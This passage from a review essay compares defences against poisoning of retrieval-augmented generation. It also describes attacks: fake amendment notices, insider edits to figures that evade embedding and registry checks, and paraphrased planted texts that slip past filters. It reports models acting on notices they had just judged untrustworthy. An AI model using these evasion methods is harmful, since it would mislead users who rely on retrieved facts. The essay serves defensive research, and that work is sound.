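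It is unclear how the system obtains the influence value. The obvious method is to remove each item in turn and generate the answer again. The defence in *RAGuard* (2026) does this for whole documents, which takes one extra model run per document. Cordon-MAS makes only three or four model calls per question, too few for a separate run for each claim. Its published audit prompt also doesn't mention influence. It has the Auditor report the fraction of supporting claims, any signs that someone planted the claim, such as sensational language, and a verdict of high, uncertain or low risk. The formula may describe a value that the Auditor should approximate rather than calculate.

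### Results on five datasets

The researchers tested the system on five question sets from BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks, using 43 to 50 questions from each. They retrieved ten documents per question and used the model DeepSeek-Chat for every agent. The planted texts followed the robust attack of Hu and colleagues. Another model judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim.

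The strongest competing defence was RobustRAG (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*), which was designed to tolerate a few bad passages. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, generates an answer from each group separately and combines the answers. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Dataset | No defence | RobustRAG | Cordon-MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
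| SciFact (scientific claims) | 62.0% | 44.0% | 2.0% |
| FiQA (finance) | 18.0% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| Natural Questions | 8.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| MS MARCO (web search) | 20.9% | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 28.6% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 27.5% | 14.3% | 2.1% |

The attack succeeded against Cordon-MAS on 5 of 241 questions (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 4.8%). SciFact accounts for almost half of the improvement over the undefended system. Natural Questions left little room for improvement because the attack succeeded against the undefended system on only 4 of 49 questions.

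The attack also succeeded much less often here than in its original tests, where Hu and colleagues reported 86% to 92% success across several answering models. They used different questions and gave the model three documents instead of ten, but they also found that their planted text often determined the answer even among many genuine documents. The 27.5% starting point therefore needs explaining, and *Cordon-MAS* doesn't explain it.

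RobustRAG is closer to Cordon-MAS than the comparison suggests. In one version, RobustRAG extracts keywords from the separate answers, keeps those that occur often enough, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords alone, so the last step follows the Cordon Principle. Cordon-MAS objects that RobustRAG's intermediate models read raw text, but the Extractor in Cordon-MAS also reads raw text.

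The test may also have put RobustRAG at a disadvantage. By default, Xiang and colleagues put each passage in its own group, so one planted passage can corrupt only one answer in ten. The sample outputs in *Cordon-MAS* refer to "both groups", which suggests the passages were split into only two, so one planted passage could corrupt half the answers. Xiang and colleagues mainly studied one bad passage in ten, and with five in ten their guarantee no longer holds.

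With Cordon-MAS, attack success on SciFact and Natural Questions was between 0% and 6% for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen2.5-32B, all of which are now old models. On SciFact, the undefended rates were 38% to 52%, so the benefit was large for all three. On Natural Questions, only GPT-4o showed a clear benefit, with attack success falling from 38% to 6%. The rate for DeepSeek-Chat was 4% with or without the defence, and the rate for Qwen fell from 6% to 4%. All four agents in a run used the same model, so the Extractor and the Auditor may have shared weaknesses that a mixture of models would avoid.

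### Removing the Gate or the Auditor

The researchers also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to measure its contribution. These are the mean attack success rates across the five datasets:

| Version | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 6% |
| Without the Gate | 29% |
| Without the Auditor | 41% |

The version without the Auditor still follows the Cordon Principle, because the Synthesizer reads only claim cards. Its rate was 41%, worse than the 27.5% for undefended RAG in the main test, which suggests that isolation does not provide most of the protection. It did worse on four of the five datasets, including FiQA (57% against 18%), and better only on SciFact (51% against 62%).

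The Synthesizer's prompt may explain this, because it describes the claims as verified and forbids the model to use any other knowledge. An undefended model can sometimes reject a false passage because of what it learned in training. In one of the researchers' examples, a planted document places tracheids, the water-carrying cells of plants, in the wrong tissue, and the undefended system still gives the correct tissue, xylem. The Synthesizer is not allowed to use its training this way, so without an audit it has to treat planted claims as established facts.

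Without the Gate, which refuses to answer when the evidence looks thin, the system had isolation and an audit, but its 29% rate was about the same as with no defence. Together, these results suggest that the audit and the refusals protect the system more than the isolation does. The ablation tested false claims, so isolation may still help against planted instructions, which need to reach a model that could follow them.

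This reading has a weakness, because the ablation didn't include an undefended system and the 27.5% comes from another table. The figures don't always agree between tables. The full system scored 2.1% in the main test but 6% in the ablation, which averages two random samples of questions. For the second sample, the researchers report a mean of 0.8% in one place and figures that average 6.8% in another. The undefended rate on SciFact is 62%, 54% or 43%, depending on the table. Differences this large could explain part of the gap between 41% and 27.5%, but they are unlikely to explain a threefold increase on FiQA.

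A more direct experiment would keep the Auditor and the Gate but also let the Synthesizer read the raw documents. If attack success stayed low, that would mean isolation contributes little. The researchers did not report such an experiment.

### Refusals and wrong answers

The judge in these tests counts "I don't know" as a rejection of the attacker's claim, so a system that refused every question would have an attack success rate of 0%. This matters for Cordon-MAS because its Gate blocked an average of 67% of the poisoned questions that remained after the audit. Even with no planted documents, Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions. RobustRAG and the undefended system answered all of them, so they had more chances to give the attacker's answer.

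The judge agreed with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 98 of 100 answers. It therefore seems to apply its categories reliably, but the categories don't measure whether an answer is useful. For example, both systems' answers to a question about tracheids count as successful defences, although the undefended system named the right tissue, whereas Cordon-MAS answered that tracheids are "part of the plant body" and transport water and minerals.

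The share of correct answers under attack would distinguish these outcomes. In one test by Xiang and colleagues, with one planted passage among ten, RobustRAG answered 72% of questions correctly and the undefended system 16%. *Cordon-MAS* reports accuracy only for clean documents, so its results don't show how often its system answers correctly under attack.

### Planted documents that produced no claims

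The researchers also counted how many planted documents got through each stage. On average, the system retrieved 151 planted documents per dataset, but only 42 of them yielded claims. The Auditor rejected 86% of those claims and certified about seven. Most of the planted documents thus dropped out before the audit, because the Extractor either judged them irrelevant or failed to process them properly. The researchers acknowledge that a better Extractor could raise the attack success rate, but might also help the system answer more clean questions.

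The counts of planted claims that the Auditor certified don't match the attack results very well. It certified none on SciFact and MS MARCO, yet those datasets account for three of the five successful attacks. On HotpotQA it certified 16, and no attack succeeded. The false answers may have come from the Synthesizer, from errors by the judge or from a separate run. The counts don't support the researchers' explanation that the remaining 2.1% consists mainly of claims that passed every check.

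The Cordon-MAS paper also doesn't report how many genuine claims the Auditor rejects. Rejecting 86% of planted claims is impressive if the Auditor rejects 5% of genuine ones, but not if it rejects 80%. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reviewed 21 other evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate for the settings they used.

Kumar and Sahaym also showed that results can depend heavily on how researchers build the planted texts. In at least eight of the evaluations, the texts contained the exact question the user would ask. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from such texts, the retriever still found 93% of them, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. Cordon-MAS doesn't look for that cue, but its Auditor relies on planted claims lacking support, which makes the number of planted documents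 per question crucial.

### One planted document or five

*Cordon-MAS* describes its standard attack as one planted document per question, which would be 10% of the ten documents the system retrieves. Elsewhere, it reports that planted documents made up about 47% of the results. On SciFact, the system retrieved 238 planted documents for 50 questions, or nearly five per question, which agrees with the higher figure. Only the MS MARCO count fits a single-document attack.

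The Auditor rejected every planted claim that the Extractor found on SciFact. This is surprising because, if the five documents for a question made the same claim, they should have supported each other and received low risk scores. The documents may have worded the claim too differently for the matching rule to detect the agreement, or the Auditor may not have followed the formula.

Besides the claims to be checked, the audit prompt lists a second input, "clean reference claims", and the researchers don't explain where these come from. They may be claims from the other retrieved documents. But if the experiment took them from documents already known to be genuine, the Auditor had information that no operator would have during a real attack, and the low attack success rates would be weak evidence of how well the system performs in use. The researchers state that their defence needs no labels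 showing which documents are genuine, so they need to explain the source of the reference claims before anyone can rely on the results.

The same researchers also tested the attack on a new, larger sample of about 100 SciFact questions. It succeeded 26.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% in the main test, even though they had added a plausibility check to the audit. They consider the larger sample the more reliable estimate for SciFact, so the 2.1% average should not be quoted without the 26.5% figure.

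## Labelling documents by their origin before retrieval

The Auditor in Cordon-MAS compares claims without regard to who made them, so two planted documents that agree can support each other. Another approach labels each document by its issuer when it enters the collection. Planting several versions of a document doesn't change who issued them, so the label also helps against coordinated documents.

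### Why wording can't establish origin

A defence that examines only the surface of a text "operates on exactly the space the attacker controls" (*RAGSentinel*, 2026). The attacker can also write claims of authority into that text. The attack in *ToxicRAG* (2026), for example, uses a single document that explains why an earlier answer no longer holds and cites several supposedly independent authorities for the new one.

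Official documents are easy to imitate in this way because they change by amendment. In a master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), Yingyan He planted fake amendment notices in a question-answering system for UK building rules. One notice changed the minimum width of certain escape stairs from 800 mm to 900 mm. All 18 answers in this part of the study repeated the fake value and stated that a 2026 amendment had replaced the original. Many also gave the true value as the older rule, so the automatic scoring marked them correct.

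A genuine amendment would read the same way, so the system needs information from outside the text to tell which one the government issued. Retrieval software often lacks this information. As Mohanty and colleagues point out, the widely used search library FAISS does not record who owns a document or who may add one, so the operator has to record this separately.

### Signatures and trust tiers in RAGShield

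*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies this idea to systems that answer citizens' questions about taxes and benefits. The first version, from April 2026, relies on signed attestations, which state who issued a document. The issuer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone without the private key alters the document, the check fails.

RAGShield places each document in one of five trust tiers and gives it a trust value. The retriever then ranks documents by

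score = similarity × trust^α,

where α sets how much trust matters. At α = 0, every trust factor equals 1 and only similarity counts. Suppose a public comment matches a question more closely than an agency's own page:

| Document | Similarity | Trust | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Agency page | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

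With α = 1, the agency page ranks first. Rewriting the comment to match the question perfectly would raise its score only to 0.3, and any agency page with a similarity above 0.375 would still outrank it. A barely relevant agency page can therefore also outrank a comment that answers the question correctly.

Ranking alone doesn't keep the comment away from the model. If the system retrieves five chunks and the agency has published only two on the subject, the comment may still be among the five. RAGShield therefore sets a minimum trust value for sensitive questions. Its taint rules also pass the document's label to its chunks and then to the answer.

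In their survey, Xu and colleagues name two other defences based on provenance. D-RAG decentralises provenance and access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers attaches cryptographic provenance to the path from evidence to answer.

### A bound on attack success

Patil also gives a bound for collections in which only some documents have attestations. If *p* is the share that does, then

attack success ≤ (1 − *p*) × baseline attack success.

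For example, if attacks succeed 90% of the time without the defence and 80% of documents have attestations, the bound is 0.2 × 90% = 18%. The bound assumes that nobody can forge a signature, so it doesn't cover an insider who has a valid key or an outsider who steals one.

The bound also treats attack success as proportional to the share of unattested documents, which is doubtful. Zou and colleagues needed only five planted texts in a collection of about 2.7 million. If the system still retrieves from the unattested 20%, an attacker can put all five texts there, and *p* has no effect on how closely they match the question. The low ranking and the minimum trust value may stop the attack, but the formula includes neither.

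### Results of the first version

The first test used 500 passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions, with simulated signatures. The overall attack success rate was 0%. Even if all 200 questions were under attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

When the system checked only provenance, insider attacks succeeded 8% to 11% of the time, because an insider's documents have valid signatures. RAGShield adds content checks to catch these attacks. Insiders who edited an existing document instead of adding a new one still succeeded 17.5% of the time. The overall attack success rate of 0% doesn't include this result.

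Attack success also rose when the collection already contained poisoned documents. Checks on new documents miss these, and an operator who attests the existing collection without reviewing it also attests any poisoned documents in it.

The test gives little support to trust-weighted ranking itself, because the content checks alone also reached 0% and the results were the same at α = 0, when trust has no effect on the ranking. Mohanty and colleagues also use provenance as part of a trust score for reranking, along with a screen for new documents and a vote between models. When an attacker got past the screen by changing only the documents' formatting, attacks on Natural Questions succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% for an undefended system. This result doesn't isolate the effect of provenance from the rest of the system, but combining provenance with other signals in a score was not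 enough to stop the attack.

### A strict filter and a label that got lost

The filter that He tested on the building rules is simpler and stricter. The operator keeps a manifest, a list of the official documents with a hash of each. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. Chunks from documents outside the manifest don't reach the model.

The test covered 72 attacked questions, with three answers to each. The filter cut attack success from 15.7% to 2.3% and raised the share of correct answers from 42% to 86%. The system didn't refuse any of the questions. This is better evidence for checking provenance than the RAGShield test because the filter was the only defence and checked only origin.

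The filter removed every planted chunk, yet five of the 216 answers still gave the attacker's value. Labels can get lost because LightRAG, the system in the experiment, retrieves text chunks but also builds a graph of the things mentioned in the documents and the relationships between them. A model writes short descriptions for this graph without recording which document they came from. In two similar cases from a later run, the planted claim was in the graph descriptions given to the answering model. Taint tracking would have labelled these descriptions as untrusted.

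The same leak hid the filter's effect on genuine documents missing from the manifest. The experiment added a genuine 2026 amendment and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 with the amendment in the manifest and 17 with the amendment indexed but missing from the manifest. In the last case, the filter blocked all the amendment's chunks, but the wording still reached the model through the graph, as the poison had. Closing the leak would stop the poison, but the system would probably also miss new rules until someone added them to the manifest.

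### Numbers that an embedding can't distinguish

The revised version of RAGShield focuses on insiders who change figures in official documents. The first version included an embedding check meant to catch small numerical edits. In the revision, Patil changed a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 and found that the two passages' embeddings had a similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means identical direction. A threshold low enough to tolerate ordinary differences between documents would miss this edit.

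Patil tested 174 such edits with two embedding models. None changed the embedding by as much as 0.05. A $50,000 edit had about the same effect as a $1 edit because neither changes the passage's subject.

The paper also proves a limit on how far an edit can move a passage's embedding, which many models compute by averaging the vectors of the passage's *n* tokens. If an edit changes *t* of those vectors, and none moves by more than *B*, the average moves by at most (*t*/*n*) × *B*, however much the edit changes a dollar amount. But in modern embedding models, each token's vector also depends on the surrounding tokens, so changing a number can move all *n* vectors, which makes the proof less convincing than the measurements.

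Embedding-based detection alone missed 79 of 100 numerical attacks in a later test, which undercuts the first version's claim about its embedding check. Patil also notes that provenance gives no protection against these attacks, since an insider with a valid key can change a figure and sign the result.

### A registry of extracted figures

The replacement is a registry that lists each figure in the collection with its subject, any qualifier such as "single filer", its value and its unit. The software finds the values with fixed text patterns instead of a language model. If a sentence contains a number but doesn't name its subject, the software takes the subject from a nearby sentence.

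Suppose an insider adds a document that gives the standard deduction for a single filer as $15,500. The software looks up the same subject, qualifier and unit, and finds three other sources that give $15,000. No other source supports the new figure, so the software marks it as suspicious and replaces the passage with one that gives $15,000. A separate calendar check flags changes that fall outside the agency's usual update period, which for the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is October or November.

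Patil tested the registry on 2,742 passages from five IRS publications. It detected all 430 attacks, while a check based only on embeddings missed 81.6%. But the test favoured the registry, because every attack changed a figure that the software could already read and compare with another passage. The software had found 199 distinct claims, and Patil used the 86 that appeared in at least two passages. Patil made five altered versions of each, raising the figure by $1, $100, $500 or $1,000, or cutting it by about 3%. The other 113 claims may have no second source for comparison.

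When Patil wrote the attacks to avoid the text patterns, 43 of 139 got through. The software missed amounts written in words, amounts given as a percentage of last year's figure, and short forms such as "$15.5K". Patil argues that these formats would also be harder for a language model to use. This is plausible for the percentages, but a current model can easily read "$15.5K".

The test for false alarms used 100 general-knowledge passages with no government figures for the registry to check, so it provides little evidence about false alarms on official documents. IRS publications contain worked examples and old amounts that legitimately differ from the current ones, and the share of these that the registry would block is unknown.

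A poisoned registry can also mislead the system. In a smaller test with three sources per figure, the detection rate was 83% when all three were correct and 46% when all three were poisoned. The 88% rate with two poisoned sources isn't a real improvement, because the software detected that the sources disagreed and sometimes flagged the correct figure as wrong.

### Estimating reliability without signatures

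Most websites don't sign their pages, and a signature would only show who published a page, not whether that publisher is reliable. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate reliability from a source's record instead. Their system, RA-RAG, keeps each source's documents separate and answers a set of test questions from each source alone. It then works as follows:

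1. All sources start with equal weight, and a weighted vote picks an answer to each test question.
2. A source's reliability, *w*, is the share of its answers that match the winning ones. Answers of "I don't know" don't count.
3. With *N* sources, the new weight of each is *N* × *w* − 1. The system repeats the vote with these weights until they settle.

In one example with six sources, two gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series, one gave November 2017 and three had no answer. A simple vote would pick 2018. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two sources that gave 2018 at 0.26 and 0.32, so their weights were 0.56 and 0.92, a total of 1.48. The source that gave 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so RA-RAG correctly chose 2017.

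Another experiment used nine sources, some of which were mostly false. The table shows the share of correct answers on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B.

| Mostly false sources | Standard RAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| 4 of 9 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| 7 of 9 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG could identify two reliable sources among seven unreliable ones because the unreliable ones each picked a false answer at random from nine options and so rarely agreed. An attacker who controls seven websites would give the same false answer on all of them, so the result applies to independent errors but not to coordinated poisoning.

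A source's average accuracy over many questions is also weak evidence about any one document. A source could answer 199 test questions correctly and give a false answer to the one the attacker is targeting. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable account may suddenly spread falsehoods after someone hacks it, and that specialised subjects have few sources for cross-checking.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses each page's web search rank as a signal of its reliability. Search companies have spent decades making it hard to push a bad page to the top. The system answers the question from each page separately, and another model marks which answers contradict each other. The system then keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked pages.

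The researchers proved that the chance of keeping any malicious page shrinks towards zero as the number of pages grows, if at most a fifth of the pages are malicious and the contradiction model makes few enough errors. Their experiments with ten pages tested smaller cases. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions and one page that contained injected instructions, accuracy was:

| System | No attack | Top page attacked | Last page attacked |
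|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

They report similar trends for planted false statements. The defence worked better against the last page than the top one, as its design suggests.

For larger searches, Shen and colleagues' method repeatedly samples pages, favouring those with high ranks. With 50 pages, the top page is about 175 times as likely to enter a sample as the last one. This helps only if a high rank is hard to obtain. In a private collection where the retriever ranks chunks by similarity to the question, an attacker can write a poisoned text that ranks first, and the method would then favour it.

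### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If poisoned texts get past these defences, the operator can try to find them after a user complains. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, which starts from the question and the wrong answer. It sorts the stored texts by similarity to the question and divides them into groups of five. The model then answers the question from each group alone, in order, until half of the groups tested have failed to produce the wrong answer. This usually leaves a few dozen texts to examine, including planted ones that ranked too low to affect the original answer.

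RAGOrigin scores each remaining text on how similar it is to the question, how well it predicts the question's wording, and how well it predicts the wrong answer. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them, then splits the texts into two clusters and treats the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

Across five datasets and nine attacks, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine texts it examined and missed at most 1% of the poisoned ones. After the researchers removed the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. An earlier tool, RAGForensics, did nearly as well against planted false answers but failed against attacks that make the system refuse to answer. On Natural Questions, those attacks still succeeded 68% to 93% of the time after RAGForensics's clean-up, because instructions in the planted texts misled the model that inspected them. *Needle-in-RAG*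 (2026) traces poison to particular characters within a retrieved text.

Tracing depends on someone noticing the error, which is unlikely if the false answer is plausible. Zhang and colleagues also assume that users report errors honestly. A user who reports a correct answer as wrong could direct the search at the genuine documents behind it, so an operator should confirm the error before deleting anything. If the collection has provenance records, the operator can also find out who added the poisoned text and check everything else from the same source.

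## Letting the answering model read everything, with filters, voting or reasoning

Labelling documents by origin requires records that most web pages lack, and Cordon-MAS declines many questions that have good answers. Many designers therefore let the answering model read the retrieved documents and limit the damage from poisoning in other ways. Some filter out suspicious documents first, some combine answers drawn from separate documents, and some rely on the model's judgement.

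### Reasons to keep the documents

Strict isolation can discard evidence that would have defeated the attack. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, six language models answered health questions using documents of varying reliability. Adversarial documents could push agreement with the correct answer almost to zero, but one helpful document among them raised it substantially. The Auditor in Cordon-MAS might reject the helpful document's claims because the other documents don't support them.

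A model that reads everything may also reject a planted claim from its own knowledge, as in the tracheid example.

Filters can also take little compute. In its default setting, TRIS, a filter built by Munir and colleagues, takes about 0.35 seconds per question. It calls a large model only once, to write the answer, while Cordon-MAS needs three or four calls.

### RobustRAG and its certificate

The evidence for most defences consists only of test results, which a better attack can overturn. Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG in 2024 to give a guarantee that holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows the whole system. The guarantee depends on RobustRAG generating separate answers, because a planted passage can corrupt only one of them.

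Multiple-choice questions are the simplest example. Suppose the system retrieves *k* passages, of which an attacker controls at most *k′*. The planted passages push out the *k′* lowest-ranked genuine ones, and the other *k* − *k′* genuine passages each produce a vote. If the leading answer is ahead by more than *k′* of these votes, the attacker can't change the result. If one of ten passages is planted, the genuine votes might be six for Everest, two for K2 and one for another mountain. The planted passage can raise K2 only to three votes, so Everest still wins.

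Free-text answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings. RobustRAG therefore counts keywords instead, once per answer, and has the model write its final answer from those whose count reaches

μ = min(α*n*, β),

where *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and α and β are settings.

To certify a question, the software works out what an attacker with up to *k′* answers could do to this list:

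- Keywords with a count of at least μ always survive, because an added passage can't lower a count.
- Keywords with a count below μ − *k′* never survive.
- The attacker decides the fate of the keywords in between.

The software generates an answer for every combination of the in-between keywords and takes the worst score. It repeats this for each number of malicious answers up to *k′*, since extra answers can also raise μ. If there are too many combinations to check, it certifies nothing. The threshold must also exceed the number of malicious answers, or the attacker could add any word.

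A second version, suited to longer answers, adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate passages at each step. The system uses the top token if it leads by enough, and otherwise uses the token the model would have chosen without any documents.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, against 69% for ordinary RAG. It could certify a correct answer for 38% of the questions. It cut the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%. These percentages are mainly of historical interest because the models were small or are now old, such as Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, but the proof doesn't depend on the model.

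The certificate depends on the limit *k′*. Xiang and colleagues consider the problem solvable only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones, so they don't try to protect other questions. Computing a certificate also requires the genuine passages and the correct answer, which researchers have for a benchmark but an operator doesn't have for a live question. The 38% therefore measures how often the method is provably safe on a test set, and a user can't infer from it whether a particular answer is safe.

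### TRIS and TrustRAG

TRIS tries to remove planted documents before the model reads them. It has three layers:

1. A second embedding model, different from the retriever's, represents the retrieved documents. The software sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest.
2. The software compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each document and drops documents that overlap too much. This targets Zou and colleagues' attack, in which planted texts begin by repeating the question.
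3. A language model answers the question from its own knowledge, then checks each document against that answer. It drops a document only for a strong contradiction with no sign of a legitimate update. If the model is unsure, the document stays.

By default, the slow third layer runs only when the first two disagree.

TrustRAG, a filter from 2025, ranks documents by a trust score and can add a language model check. *Cordon-MAS* describes the score as a measure of consensus between sources. The table shows Munir and colleagues' results for Zou and colleagues' attack, giving the share of correct answers and then the attack success rate.

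| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% / 67% | 13% / 87% | 32% / 64% |
| RobustRAG | 63% / 2% | 5% / 1% | 76% / 5% |
| TrustRAG | 74% / 2% | 57% / 11% | 60% / 20% |
| TRIS | 74% / 3% | 58% / 14% | 76% / 4% |

RobustRAG's 5% accuracy on HotpotQA is misleading. When Munir and colleagues tuned its keyword threshold on 30 questions, accuracy reached 67% with 3% attack success, better than TRIS on both measures. They also used a simplified method of extracting keywords. They claim no general advantage for TRIS over a well-tuned RobustRAG except that it uses fewer model calls. RobustRAG needed 31 to 36 per question.

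Most of TRIS's protection comes from its overlap-check layer, which alone cut attack success on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. But an attacker can avoid this check by paraphrasing the question at the start of each text. Nearly all the paraphrased texts still reached the top 50, the check removed about one document per hundred questions, and attack success rose to 32%. Running the third layer lowered it to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

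The filter also discarded a lot of genuine evidence. In the test with paraphrased texts, the clustering layer removed about 17 of the 50 documents per question. Roughly 14 of those were genuine, and only two or three were among the five planted texts. This weakens the case for filters as a way of keeping more evidence.

When the system retrieved only five documents, attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. Munir and colleagues attribute this to clustering being unreliable with so few documents. Another likely cause is that the attacker had planted five texts, enough to take up all five retrieval slots. If the filters remove every document, TRIS passes them all to the model and logs a warning.

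The third layer has a different weakness, because it relies on the model already knowing the answer. It abstained on all ten questions about events after the model's training, so it did no harm but also gave no protection on the kind of question people most need retrieval for.

TrustRAG did much worse in *Cordon-MAS* than in Munir and colleagues' test. Attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time with it and 27.5% without it, and it blocked 27% of clean questions on average but only 12% of poisoned ones. The results probably differ because Munir and colleagues planted texts that repeated the question, whereas *Cordon-MAS* followed Hu and colleagues' attack, which was trained to produce fluent text. In *Cordon-MAS*, a debate between several models that all read the documents did better than TrustRAG, with attacks succeeding 16.8% of the time.

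### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

A defence can look strong because its designers tested it against an attack that it handles easily. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reduced this problem by testing 13 attacks and seven defences within one framework. Seven of the attacks are designed to make the system give a false answer chosen by the attacker, and the other six are designed to make it refuse to answer.

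Changes to the prompt or the retrieval process worked against refusal attacks but did little to prevent false answers. Detectors of poisoned texts had a negligible effect on most attacks. Combining detection with other changes worked best but only partly stopped the attacks.

Adding more correct text to the collection helped considerably. The researchers made two larger versions of each collection by adding correct texts close to the target questions. The table gives attack success rates for Zou and colleagues' basic attack and for one version of CorruptRAG, the attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

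| Attack and dataset | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic attack, Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, Natural Questions | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Basic attack, MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG, MS MARCO | 96% | 66% | 44% |

Attack success fell partly because the extra texts crowded out planted ones during retrieval. But how the model used the retrieved texts also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues retrieved more texts from the expanded collections, more planted ones got in, yet attack success didn't rise. This supports giving the model plenty of evidence, though that helps less with a new drug or an obscure company, because there are few true texts to add.

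Attacks also succeeded much less often against systems that decide for each question whether to retrieve anything. When such a system answers a familiar question from memory, it doesn't retrieve the planted text.

### Noticing a falsehood and repeating it

A good prompt might replace a complicated architecture if the model reliably avoided repeating information it identified as doubtful. *Cordon-MAS* tested this with two prompt-only defences. The first told the model to look for contradictions, ignore suspicious information and prefer "I don't know" when documents conflicted. The second, Danger Evaluator, used one call to classify the set of documents as safe or dangerous. Another call answered from the documents if they were classified as safe, and from the model's own knowledge otherwise.

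| Defence | SciFact | Natural Questions | Mean | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 14% | 34% | 0% |
| Look for contradictions | 40% | 8% | 24% | 82% |
| Danger Evaluator | 14% | 6% | 10% | 36% |
| Cordon-MAS | 0% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

The first four columns of the table name the defence and give the attack success against it, and the last gives the share of poisoned questions on which the system said it didn't know. The researchers cite the 24% as proof of the monitoring-control gap, because the model endorsed false claims even after noting contradictions in its reasoning. They don't report how many of the 24 endorsements followed a noted contradiction, and they need that number to support their claim.

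The 24% attack success rate and the 82% refusal rate also conflict. A refusal is supposed to count as rejecting the attacker's claim, so the two should total at most 100%, but they add up to 106%. Some answers may have been counted as both. For example, "I don't know for certain, but recent studies confirm the claim" contains a refusal and a hedged endorsement. One published version of the judge's prompt counts hedged endorsements as successful attacks. A shorter version, which the researchers say they used for all the automatic scoring, has no rule for refusals or hedged endorsements.

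If both percentages cover the same 100 questions, at least six answers must have counted as both endorsing the false claim and doubting it. All 24 endorsements might have, in which case the model never stated the false claim without also expressing doubt. Alternatively, the 82% may describe only Natural Questions, where attack success was 8% and the figures would be consistent. The experiment shows that the prompt was an unsatisfactory defence, but without the individual answers, it is unclear how often a model recognises a falsehood and then asserts it.

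If the Danger Evaluator's first call returns "dangerous", the second call reads no documents. *Cordon-MAS* groups it with defences that leave the answering model exposed to untrusted text, but that description doesn't fit this case. The Danger Evaluator's lower attack success suggests that detection works better when software uses the result to control what the model reads next. This control is crude because one suspicious document causes the system to discard the genuine ones too.

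In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the gap more directly. They wrote 196 false notices, such as payment requests and changes of schedule, and paired each with a legitimate one. A model first rated a notice's credibility from one to seven. It then received a user's request to act on the notice, along with simulated tools to do so. The table gives the share of false notices on which each model carried out the harmful action. The last column covers only notices the model had rated three or lower.

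| Model | Without a rating | After a rating | After a low rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% |

All five models often acted on notices they had just called untrustworthy. This is strong evidence that the doubts a model states don't control what it does next. The evidence is less direct for question answering, because a user had asked for the action and the models may have put obeying the user first.

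Asking for a rating still reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average. This fits an earlier result, reported in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), that corrections worked best early in a model's reasoning, before a false premise had spread. In that earlier work, false premises cut accuracy by 10% to 72% even when the model knew the truth, and explicit instructions to correct them succeeded less than half the time.

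A warning about misinformation helped four of the five models in Kanaan and colleagues' test, but it could also make them reject good information. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the warning reduced harmful actions from 29% to 7% but also reduced legitimate ones from 89% to 48%, which a test that counted only harmful actions would not have shown.

### Whether reading a text means being influenced by it

*Cordon-MAS* argues that no prompt can close the gap, because a model can't judge a passage without giving it some weight through attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens. A prompt may reduce that weight but can't guarantee that it reaches zero.

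This may be true of the internal numbers without being true of the answer. Suppose the model always picks the token with the highest score, and the correct token leads the next best by Δ. If the planted text changes every score by at most ε, the correct token still wins whenever

2ε < Δ.

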